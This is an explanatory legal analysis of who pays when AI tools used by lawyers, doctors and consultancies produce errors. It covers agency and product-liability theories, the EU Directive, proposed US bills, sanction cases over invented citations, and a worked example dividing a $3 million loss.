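The ruling matters most directly to a consultancy that uses AI to screen job applicants for a client, because a rejected applicant might be able to sue the vendor. It helps a client who received bad legal or tax advice much less, because no general rule of malpractice law defines a lawyer to include "any agent" of the lawyer. Without a statute that does so, agency mainly makes the firm liable for what its agent does. The agent is liable to the client only if it breached a duty it owed directly to the client, so the client again faces the rule on purely financial loss.

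A vendor also cannot be an agent unless the relationship meets the legal test. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, sets out the four elements:

1. The firm agrees that the vendor will act for it.
2. The vendor acts on the firm's behalf.
3. The firm has a right to control the vendor.
4. The vendor agrees, or simply performs the service.

An agency relationship requires control, which is difficult to establish because a customer cannot inspect how the model reaches its answers. Chang argues that the customer has enough control if it can change settings, override results or end the contract. OpenAI's agreement states that OpenAI and its customers are not each other's agents, but Chang points out that such a statement does not bind a court.

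Chang would separate agents from tools by asking who makes the decision. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a man sued for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about him. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had chosen the question and recognised within about 90 minutes that the answer was false, so on Chang's test he remained the decision-maker. A lawyer who reviews a draft from Harvey is in a similar position. A hospital that let software reject referrals without review would be closer to the employers in *Mobley*.

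Some tools fall between these cases because people could reject their recommendations but almost never do. Chang would treat the vendors of such tools as agents, and suggests that a claimant could use a vendor's advertising about time saved as evidence. This is a sensible way to stop token human review from protecting a vendor. If the same approach applied to professional tools, a vendor that encouraged doctors to accept its rankings without reading the referrals would have a weaker argument that the doctors made the decisions. But Chang's proposal concerns hiring law, and an ordinary client would still need to identify a duty that the vendor had breached.

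Other statutes can make a vendor directly liable. In January 2026, job applicants sued the hiring vendor Eightfold under laws on credit and background reports. Chang thinks the applicants' lawyers chose those laws because Eightfold's product only makes recommendations.

### Unauthorised practice of law or medicine

American states restrict the practice of law and medicine to licence holders. To sue a vendor under these laws, a claimant would generally have to show that the vendor had no licence, that its product applied law or medical knowledge to a particular person's situation, and that the statute allows a private claim. Many states leave enforcement mainly to officials. Missouri lets customers recover three times what they paid for unauthorised legal work, but a law firm's client has normally paid the vendor nothing.

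In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the seller of an online bankruptcy program had practised law without a licence. The program chose which of the user's property to protect from creditors and which legal provisions to cite.

The closest recent claim against a developer came in March 2026, when Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence when it helped a woman try to reopen a disability case she had already settled, and says it had to spend heavily on answering her filings. Even a win for the insurer would do little to establish whether a firm's client can sue a vendor, because the insurer was the woman's opponent and she had dismissed her lawyer. In 2023, an Illinois law firm's claim against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", failed because the firm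 could not show that the company had harmed it.

If a lawyer reviews and adopts a draft, the lawyer is practising law and the tool is assisting, much as a paralegal would. The same is generally true of a doctor who uses a diagnostic tool. This route is therefore more promising for people who consulted a chatbot instead of a professional. It would not help them in England, where anyone may give general legal advice and the law reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation.

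California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI developers from using terms that imply a licensed professional is providing medical care or advice. The state's licensing boards enforce the ban. It does not prevent a vendor from selling a clearly labelled tool to doctors.

Clients of professional firms have brought few publicly known claims against vendors, which fits Testudo's finding about law firms. Some clients may have settled privately, but the legal obstacles are enough to explain why public claims are rare.

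### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 will give injured people in the European Union a stronger claim. It requires member states to apply new product liability rules to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, even if customers use it over the internet. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

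The European Commission proposed the Directive in September 2022 alongside an AI Liability Directive, which, as Narayanan and Potkewitz describe, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI. The Commission abandoned the AI Liability Directive in 2025.

To see how the new rules would work, suppose an AI summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, the doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient spends two weeks in intensive care.

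- *Who can claim.* The patient can, because the Directive protects individuals who suffer physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm. Compensation includes resulting losses such as missed wages.
- *What counts as the product.* The vendor may argue that a summary is information, which the Directive's preamble excludes. The patient would answer that the defect lies in software whose purpose is to summarise records safely. That answer seems better, but courts have yet to settle the point.
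- *Proof.* A court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or its effect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or effect is likely.
- *The doctor's mistake.* The vendor still owes the patient full compensation if the doctor's carelessness contributed to the injury. The vendor may then be able to recover a share from the hospital.
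- *Contract terms.* The vendor cannot limit or exclude its liability to the patient, whatever its contract with the hospital provides.

The patient might also be able to sue the developer of the model inside the product, because makers of defective components can be liable. A warning that the model's output may be wrong could affect how much safety people are entitled to expect, but it would not by itself defeat the claim.

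If a lawyer files a brief containing an invented case and an individual client loses a €500,000 claim, the Directive does not cover the loss because it is purely financial. A company that lost the same case would have no claim under the Directive at all. The Directive covers lost or corrupted data only if the owner did not use it for professional purposes, so it would cover a person's family photographs but not a business's accounts.

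The client with the lost lawsuit would have trouble proving the loss whichever legal route it used. If the claim had a 40% chance of success, an English court could award 40% of its value, or €200,000. Most American courts would award nothing unless the client proved that the original claim would probably have succeeded.

A tool that was on the market before the Directive's start date remains under the old rules unless the vendor substantially changes it. Switching to a new model might count as a substantial change. If a member state is late in passing a law to implement the Directive, a patient there cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company.

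### The AI LEAD Act and other American bills

American bills could reach some of the financial losses that the EU rules leave out. The most detailed is the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September. A developer would be liable for harm, including "financial or reputational injury", if it failed to take reasonable care in the design or warnings, broke an express warranty, or sold a defective and unreasonably dangerous system. For defective systems, it would be liable even if it took every possible care and had no contract with the claimant.

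To win a design defect claim, the claimant would normally have to show that the developer could have reduced the risk with a reasonable alternative design. The client whose lawyer filed the invented case could argue that the tool should have checked every citation against a database before displaying it. That is easier to prove than a general complaint that the model should have been more accurate.

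| Loss caused by a model error | EU Directive | AI LEAD Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| A patient has an allergic reaction | Covered | Covered |
| An individual loses a lawsuit | Not covered | Covered, if the client proves a defect or lack of care and that it caused the loss |
| A company loses a lawsuit | Not covered | Probably no claim of its own |

The last row reflects a mismatch in the bill. Its headings refer to harm to businesses, and its definition of a claimant includes companies, but section 301 allows only individuals, classes of individuals and government lawyers to sue.

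Section 201 would bar a developer from including terms in its contract with a "deployer", such as a law firm that uses the tool, that waive any right, rule out "any forum or procedure" or "unreasonably" limit liability for these harms. Courts could not enforce such terms. This would threaten mandatory arbitration clauses and class action waivers. The effect on a liability cap of twelve months' fees is less certain, because the bill does not define an unreasonable limit. A vendor would argue that such caps are normal in software contracts, while a firm would argue that they leave almost nothing to pay a seriously harmed client.

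The bill would also remove many firms from a case. If the developer is in court and can pay, section 302 requires the judge to dismiss a deployer that neither substantially modified nor intentionally misused the product. The dismissal appears to cover only claims under the bill, which would leave ordinary malpractice claims in place, but the drafting could be clearer. A firm that builds its own tool on a developer's model might not get this protection, because the bill defines developers to include anyone who designs or codes an AI system for their own commercial use.

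The bill has not become law. Policy Soup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that applying it to harm from before its enactment could be unfair and raise constitutional problems. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* says it is unclear whether the Trump administration would support the bill.

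Other proposals from autumn 2026 overlap with it. The CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for people who have no contract with a developer to sue it, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a narrower bill that would create civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

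*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. This could leave clients worse off if the override also blocked claims under state law and the federal duty gave them no right to sue.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would do nearly the opposite of the AI LEAD Act. It would protect developers from civil claims over errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish how they designed and tested their models and document known failures. They would lose the protection if they acted recklessly. The bill has not become law either.

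### Should vendors have to accept liability?

Clients did not agree to the contract between the vendor and the firm, so the usual argument for holding people to their bargains does not apply to them. They may also have no other source of compensation if the professional took reasonable care. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the AI LEAD Act adds that liability gives companies a reason to build safer systems without prescribing how.

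Modern Action, a site that summarises bills, lists the main objections to the AI LEAD Act: slower innovation, higher costs, the difficulty of defining a defect and the burden on small developers. The objection about costs is only partly right, because somebody already pays for the errors and vendor liability would move that cost to vendors. Lawsuits with more defendants do add legal fees, though. Chang notes that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced liability as agents for decades without their industries collapsing. But a staffing agency knows which employers it serves and what they need, while a general-purpose model may answer questions in every profession.

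Defining a defect is harder. Counting every wrong answer would make the vendor liable for any bad advice its customers give because of the model, while excluding expected errors would leave clients without compensation for most errors. The AI LEAD Act's reasonable alternative design test is a workable compromise because it covers errors that the vendor could have prevented at a reasonable cost.

Liability to clients also may not change who finally pays. Chang expects vendors and their customers to reallocate it through indemnities, and some vendors already require firms to reimburse them when a client sues. The EU Directive prevents a vendor from limiting its liability to an injured patient, but does not stop a hospital from agreeing to repay the vendor. The patient is still better off, because the vendor must pay even if the hospital cannot. But the vendor has much less incentive to prevent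 errors if it expects to be repaid. The AI LEAD Act might go further than the Directive, since a court could treat such an indemnity as an unreasonable limit on the developer's liability.

The case for mandatory liability is strongest for physical injuries and for faults a careful professional could not find. It is weaker for an invented citation, especially if the lawyer is insured and the client can recover in full from the firm. The RISE Act's protection would be reasonable for errors that are easy to check, and its disclosure duties would give firms information they can rarely get by contract. But the Act would also protect a negligent developer from liability for a fault no professional could detect, provided the developer was not reckless and had published the required documents.

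## Who has paid so far, and how one loss would be divided

Professional firms and their clients have borne the cost of the AI errors that have become public. The published accounts of the eight cases below mention no contribution from a vendor.

| Case | AI tool | Who paid | What the client lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) | The law firm's internal platform | Three lawyers, $5,000 in total | No loss reported |
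| *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) | CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini | Two law firms, $31,100 | A dispute over access to documents |
| Deloitte's report for the Australian government (2025) | OpenAI's GPT-4o, through Microsoft | Deloitte, just over A$97,000 | No further loss reported |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025–26) | Not identified | Two lawyers, who owe $110,204 | A claim for $12 million |
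| Gordon Rees's bankruptcy filings | Not reported | The firm, more than $55,000 | No loss reported |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (2026) | Several, including vLex and Paxton AI, by the lawyer's account | The lawyer, who apparently owes nearly $39,000 | The whole case |
| Sullivan & Cromwell's bankruptcy motion (2026) | Not reported | No payment reported | No loss reported |
| A Michigan patient's appeal (2026) | Not reported | The lawyer, an amount still to be set | A request for a new trial |

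### Sanctions for invented citations

The largest American penalty, $110,204, came in *Couvrette*, a family dispute over a winery. *Oregon AI Sanction*, an analysis of the court orders by the legal data company Vaquill AI, explains the amount. The judge charged $500 for each of 15 non-existent cases and $1,000 for each of eight false quotations, which came to $15,500. The rest was the other side's legal fees, which he added because a lawyer who knew the fine for each invented case might decide that the time saved was worth it.

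The lead lawyer owes $95,999. The local lawyer, who had left the briefs entirely to him, owes $14,206. By 12 June 2026 the lead lawyer had still not paid the $15,500, and in July he told the court that he had never used AI.

The judge also permanently dismissed the claims of the client, Joanne Couvrette. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports she had sought $12 million. Her loss is hard to classify because the judge found she had probably used the AI herself and because nobody knows what her claims were worth.

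American federal rules bar a judge from fining clients for their lawyer's false legal arguments, but the client can still lose the case. In *Flycatcher*, the judge entered judgment against a company because its lawyer kept filing invented citations after she had warned him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) says the company's remedy is presumably a malpractice claim against the lawyer. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports a further order in October, apparently in the same case, requiring the lawyer to pay those who had uncovered his use of AI.

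The Michigan client was a patient suing a hospital. Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Attorney’s AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the patient's lawyer failed to win a new trial and must pay damages and expenses. The appeal might have failed even without the invented precedents, so the patient would have to prove that they changed the outcome before recovering anything from the lawyer.

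The order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025) is the best evidence of why a firm would struggle to pass such a cost to its vendor. A lawyer used three AI tools to prepare an outline, and colleagues at a second firm put his research into a brief without checking it. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The lawyer told the court he did not know whether a tool had made the mistakes or he had copied his research incorrectly. Thomson Reuters sells two of the tools and Google sells the third, so the firms could not have proved which company to claim against or that it had broken a promise.

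The $31,100 did not cover everyone's costs either. State Farm had spent nearly $25,000 on its own brief and a hearing but recovered $5,000, so it bore almost $20,000 of the cost of its opponent's error. The other $26,100 repaid the fees of the special master, a retired judge appointed to handle the dispute. The client paid no money, but the special master refused her request for documents because of her lawyers' conduct, while accepting that she was not at fault.

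The firm in *Wadsworth* said that "our internal artificial intelligence platform" had hallucinated the cases, according to 404 Media. A firm that uses its own software has no application vendor to claim against.

Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent New York law firm, had safeguards against AI errors, but they failed. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) describes the firm's letter of 18 April about an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained more than 40 errors, according to Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks*. PYMNTS reports that the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policies and that a second internal review missed the invented citations. The firm then rechecked every filing in the matter, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI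 Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026), so it bore at least the cost of that work. A firm with the same policies could truthfully have answered "yes" to the question on Marsh's insurance form about whether it had an AI policy.

Paying early can limit the consequences for a firm. ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees* reports that Gordon Rees volunteered to pay more than $55,000 for other parties' legal fees. The judge then reprimanded the lawyer responsible but did not sanction the firm.

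Most penalties are small compared with a serious malpractice claim. One lawyer for State Farm had to pay $999.99, one cent less than the amount that requires a report to the California bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay C$31,150 to Ontario's legal regulator, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). That was the highest Canadian amount an expert knew of in June.

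Sanctions are also harder to pass on to a vendor or insurer than compensation. A federal appeals court said in June 2026 that a lawyer breaks the rules "at the point of signing and filing", regardless of whether a person or an AI made up the case. A vendor would argue that the lawyer was sanctioned for failing to check. Many American malpractice policies exclude fines and sanctions, so the firm often pays them itself.

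### Deloitte's partial refund

Deloitte Australia reviewed a government computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Its report cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to Paoli (2025) in Fortune. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service, according to Torre News' *Deloitte caught filing $290k government report with AI errors*.

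CFO Dive reports that the government got back just over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original price of about A$440,000. The government said that some footnotes and references were wrong but that the substance of the review stood, which may explain why it accepted a partial refund. If the department had changed its penalties because of a false finding and then had to compensate people, A$97,000 might have covered very little of the loss.

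There is no published evidence that Microsoft or OpenAI paid any of the refund. Deloitte could have privately asked Microsoft for a credit, but it would have had to explain why nobody at the firm had checked the references.

### No known recovery from a vendor

No malpractice judgment or settlement over AI output appears to have become public by early December 2026. Insurers in EPIC's survey reported more such claims, but Snape's article on the survey identifies no case or amount. No public report describes a professional firm recovering money from an AI vendor over wrong output.

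Two lawsuits test whether a developer has to pay for bad legal guidance, though neither claimant is a professional firm. Nippon Life wants OpenAI to pay $300,000 for the cost of answering ChatGPT-assisted filings, plus $10 million in punitive damages, according to Richardson's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies*. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports that a California business owner sued OpenAI in July over allegedly defective confidentiality agreements and other guidance from ChatGPT. Neither claimant is publicly known to have recovered anything.

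*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, is the best-known collection of court decisions about material invented by AI, but it does not show who ultimately paid. Vaquill AI counted 1,492 American entries in it on 12 October 2026, of which 587 involved lawyers. The database lists the AI tool, the outcome and any monetary penalty, but not what happened after the ruling. A lawyer whose vendor later repaid the whole penalty would look the same as one who paid it alone.

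Private payments could easily escape notice. A vendor might give an unhappy customer three months of free service, worth $30,000 on a $120,000 annual contract, and record it as an ordinary discount. A larger settlement would normally be confidential. Harvey's confidentiality clause covers any information that a party should recognise as confidential, although its arbitration clause does not itself require the parties to keep a dispute secret. The firm also has little reason to tell its clients that its research tool failed.

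The lack of public cases is good evidence that no court has ordered a vendor to pay a firm a large sum, because reporters would probably have covered such an order. It is weak evidence that vendors haven't given small credits or settled confidentially. Firms probably rarely recover large sums even in private, because vendors' standard terms leave firms with few claims to bargain over.

Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026), in *When the Tool Breaks*, propose three ways to make legal AI vendors pay.

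- Courts could treat the tools as products, as American courts have treated mass-produced flight charts that pilots rely on.
- They could treat advertising about reliability as an express warranty that a standard disclaimer cannot cancel.
- They could hold a vendor liable for failing to warn users about hallucination rates that it knew.

The warranty theory suits a law firm best, because damages for breach of contract can include purely financial loss, which product liability usually does not cover. The theory relies on the Uniform Commercial Code, sales rules that nearly every American state has adopted. Those rules apply to goods, and courts disagree about whether online software counts as goods. The Code's restriction on disclaimers is also subject to a rule that can keep earlier promises out of a final written contract. Harvey would point to its clause making the written terms the complete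 agreement. The failure-to-warn theory has a different problem, since vendors do warn that output may be wrong, though they do not say how often.

### A $3 million loss divided four ways

Suppose a firm pays $120,000 a year for Harvey under the published terms. The firm relies on a wrong answer from Harvey, and its client loses $3 million. The firm has a $5 million malpractice policy with a $100,000 deductible.

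The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The firm failed to take reasonable care, which caused the whole loss, and the client was not at fault.
- The firm can pay its deductible. Where an AI exclusion removes its cover, it has $1 million, all of it goes to the client, and the owners are not personally liable for the rest.
- In the third case the firm is a consultancy. Its engagement letter validly limits its total liability to $400,000, and its policy covers the claim.
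- In the first three cases nobody proves that Harvey broke its contract. In the fourth, the firm or its insurer proves a breach and that the money paid to the client was a direct loss.
- Harvey pays its minimum cap of $250,000, which is higher than the firm's annual fees. The firm and its affiliates share one cap, and no earlier claim has used any of it.
- The insurer keeps whatever Harvey pays.
- Nobody has legal costs, interest or tax to pay.

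| What happens | Client bears | Firm bears | Insurer bears | Harvey bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy responds | $0 | $100,000 | $2,900,000 | $0 |
| An AI exclusion applies and the firm has only $1 million | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The engagement letter caps liability at $400,000 | $2,600,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| The policy responds and Harvey pays its cap | $0 | $100,000 | $2,650,000 | $250,000 |

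Compared with the first case, the AI exclusion shifts the most money. The insurer pays $2.9 million less, and the firm bears $900,000 of that and the client $2 million. The engagement-letter cap shifts $2.6 million, all of it to the client, so the client loses more under the cap than under the exclusion. Harvey's payment shifts only $250,000, about 8% of the loss.

The result under the exclusion depends on the firm's wealth. If the firm had $3 million to spare, the client would lose nothing. If it had less than $400,000, the client would be worse off than under the consultancy's cap. If it had $1 million but spent $400,000 of that defending the claim, the client would receive $600,000 and bear the other $2.4 million. In the first case, the $5 million policy could cover the same defence costs even if they counted towards its limit.

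All four cases assume that the firm is liable to the client, and this assumption matters even more than the exclusion. If the firm took reasonable care and had promised no particular result, it would owe the client nothing, and the client would bear the full $3 million. The client can therefore lose more from an error that a careful reviewer would have missed than from one that got through because the firm was negligent.

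In the fourth case, Harvey's $250,000 goes to the insurer. In an American state where the policyholder recovers first, it would go to the firm instead, so the firm would bear nothing and the insurer would bear $2.75 million. The client gains nothing either way, because the firm and insurer have already paid it in full.

The client would also gain nothing if Harvey paid the consultancy whose liability is capped at $400,000. The payment would reduce the consultancy's and its insurer's losses, but the client would still bear $2.6 million. The client could gain if an exclusion applied. A firm with $1 million of its own and $250,000 from Harvey could pay the client $1.25 million, reducing the client's loss to $1.75 million. If the firm became insolvent before paying, its other creditors might take a share of that money.

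If Harvey had agreed to unlimited liability, a proven breach could make it pay the whole $3 million, slightly more than the exclusion in the firm's malpractice policy shifts to the firm. But a breach and a direct loss are difficult to prove. If the firm had a 10% chance of proving both, unlimited liability would be worth an expected $300,000 and the published cap $25,000, before legal costs. A firm that has time to negotiate only one document should therefore start with its malpractice policy, because removing the exclusion protects it even when the vendor has not breached its contract.

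A firm that pursues Harvey can keep the arbitration cheaper by claiming exactly $250,000, the most it could win under the cap, because a claim of that size would go to one arbitrator instead of three.

### Costs that fall at once and costs that spread

The table shows who bears the loss once everyone has paid. Insurers, firms and vendors can then pass some of their share on to others, often over several years.

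The insurer has already collected premiums to meet claims like this one. If it covers 2,000 similar firms, its $2.9 million comes to $1,450 per firm. It may also raise future premiums for the firm that made the mistake. An extra $40,000 a year for five years would raise that firm's total cost from $100,000 to $300,000 and reduce what the other policyholders have to cover.

The firm could recover its $300,000 by raising fees. At 1,000 matters a year, it would add $60 to each bill for five years. If competition prevents this, the firm's owners will earn less.

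Harvey's $250,000 share would equal just over two years of this customer's fees. Harvey could spread it across its customers or pass part of it to an insurer. Its agreement requires it to carry "industry-standard insurance" from an insurer with a minimum financial rating, but does not specify the amount of coverage.

An uninsured loss is much harder to spread. A firm that pays out its last $1 million will probably close, so it will have no future clients to charge. A large company that loses $2.6 million because of a consultancy's liability cap might absorb the loss or raise its prices slightly, but a retired couple who lost the same amount on bad tax advice could do neither.

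Even a client who eventually recovers everything must bear the loss until the claim is paid. If that takes three years and the client borrows $3 million at 8% simple interest, the borrowing costs $720,000. A court may award interest that covers some of this, but a client who settles to get the money sooner will often give up part of that interest.
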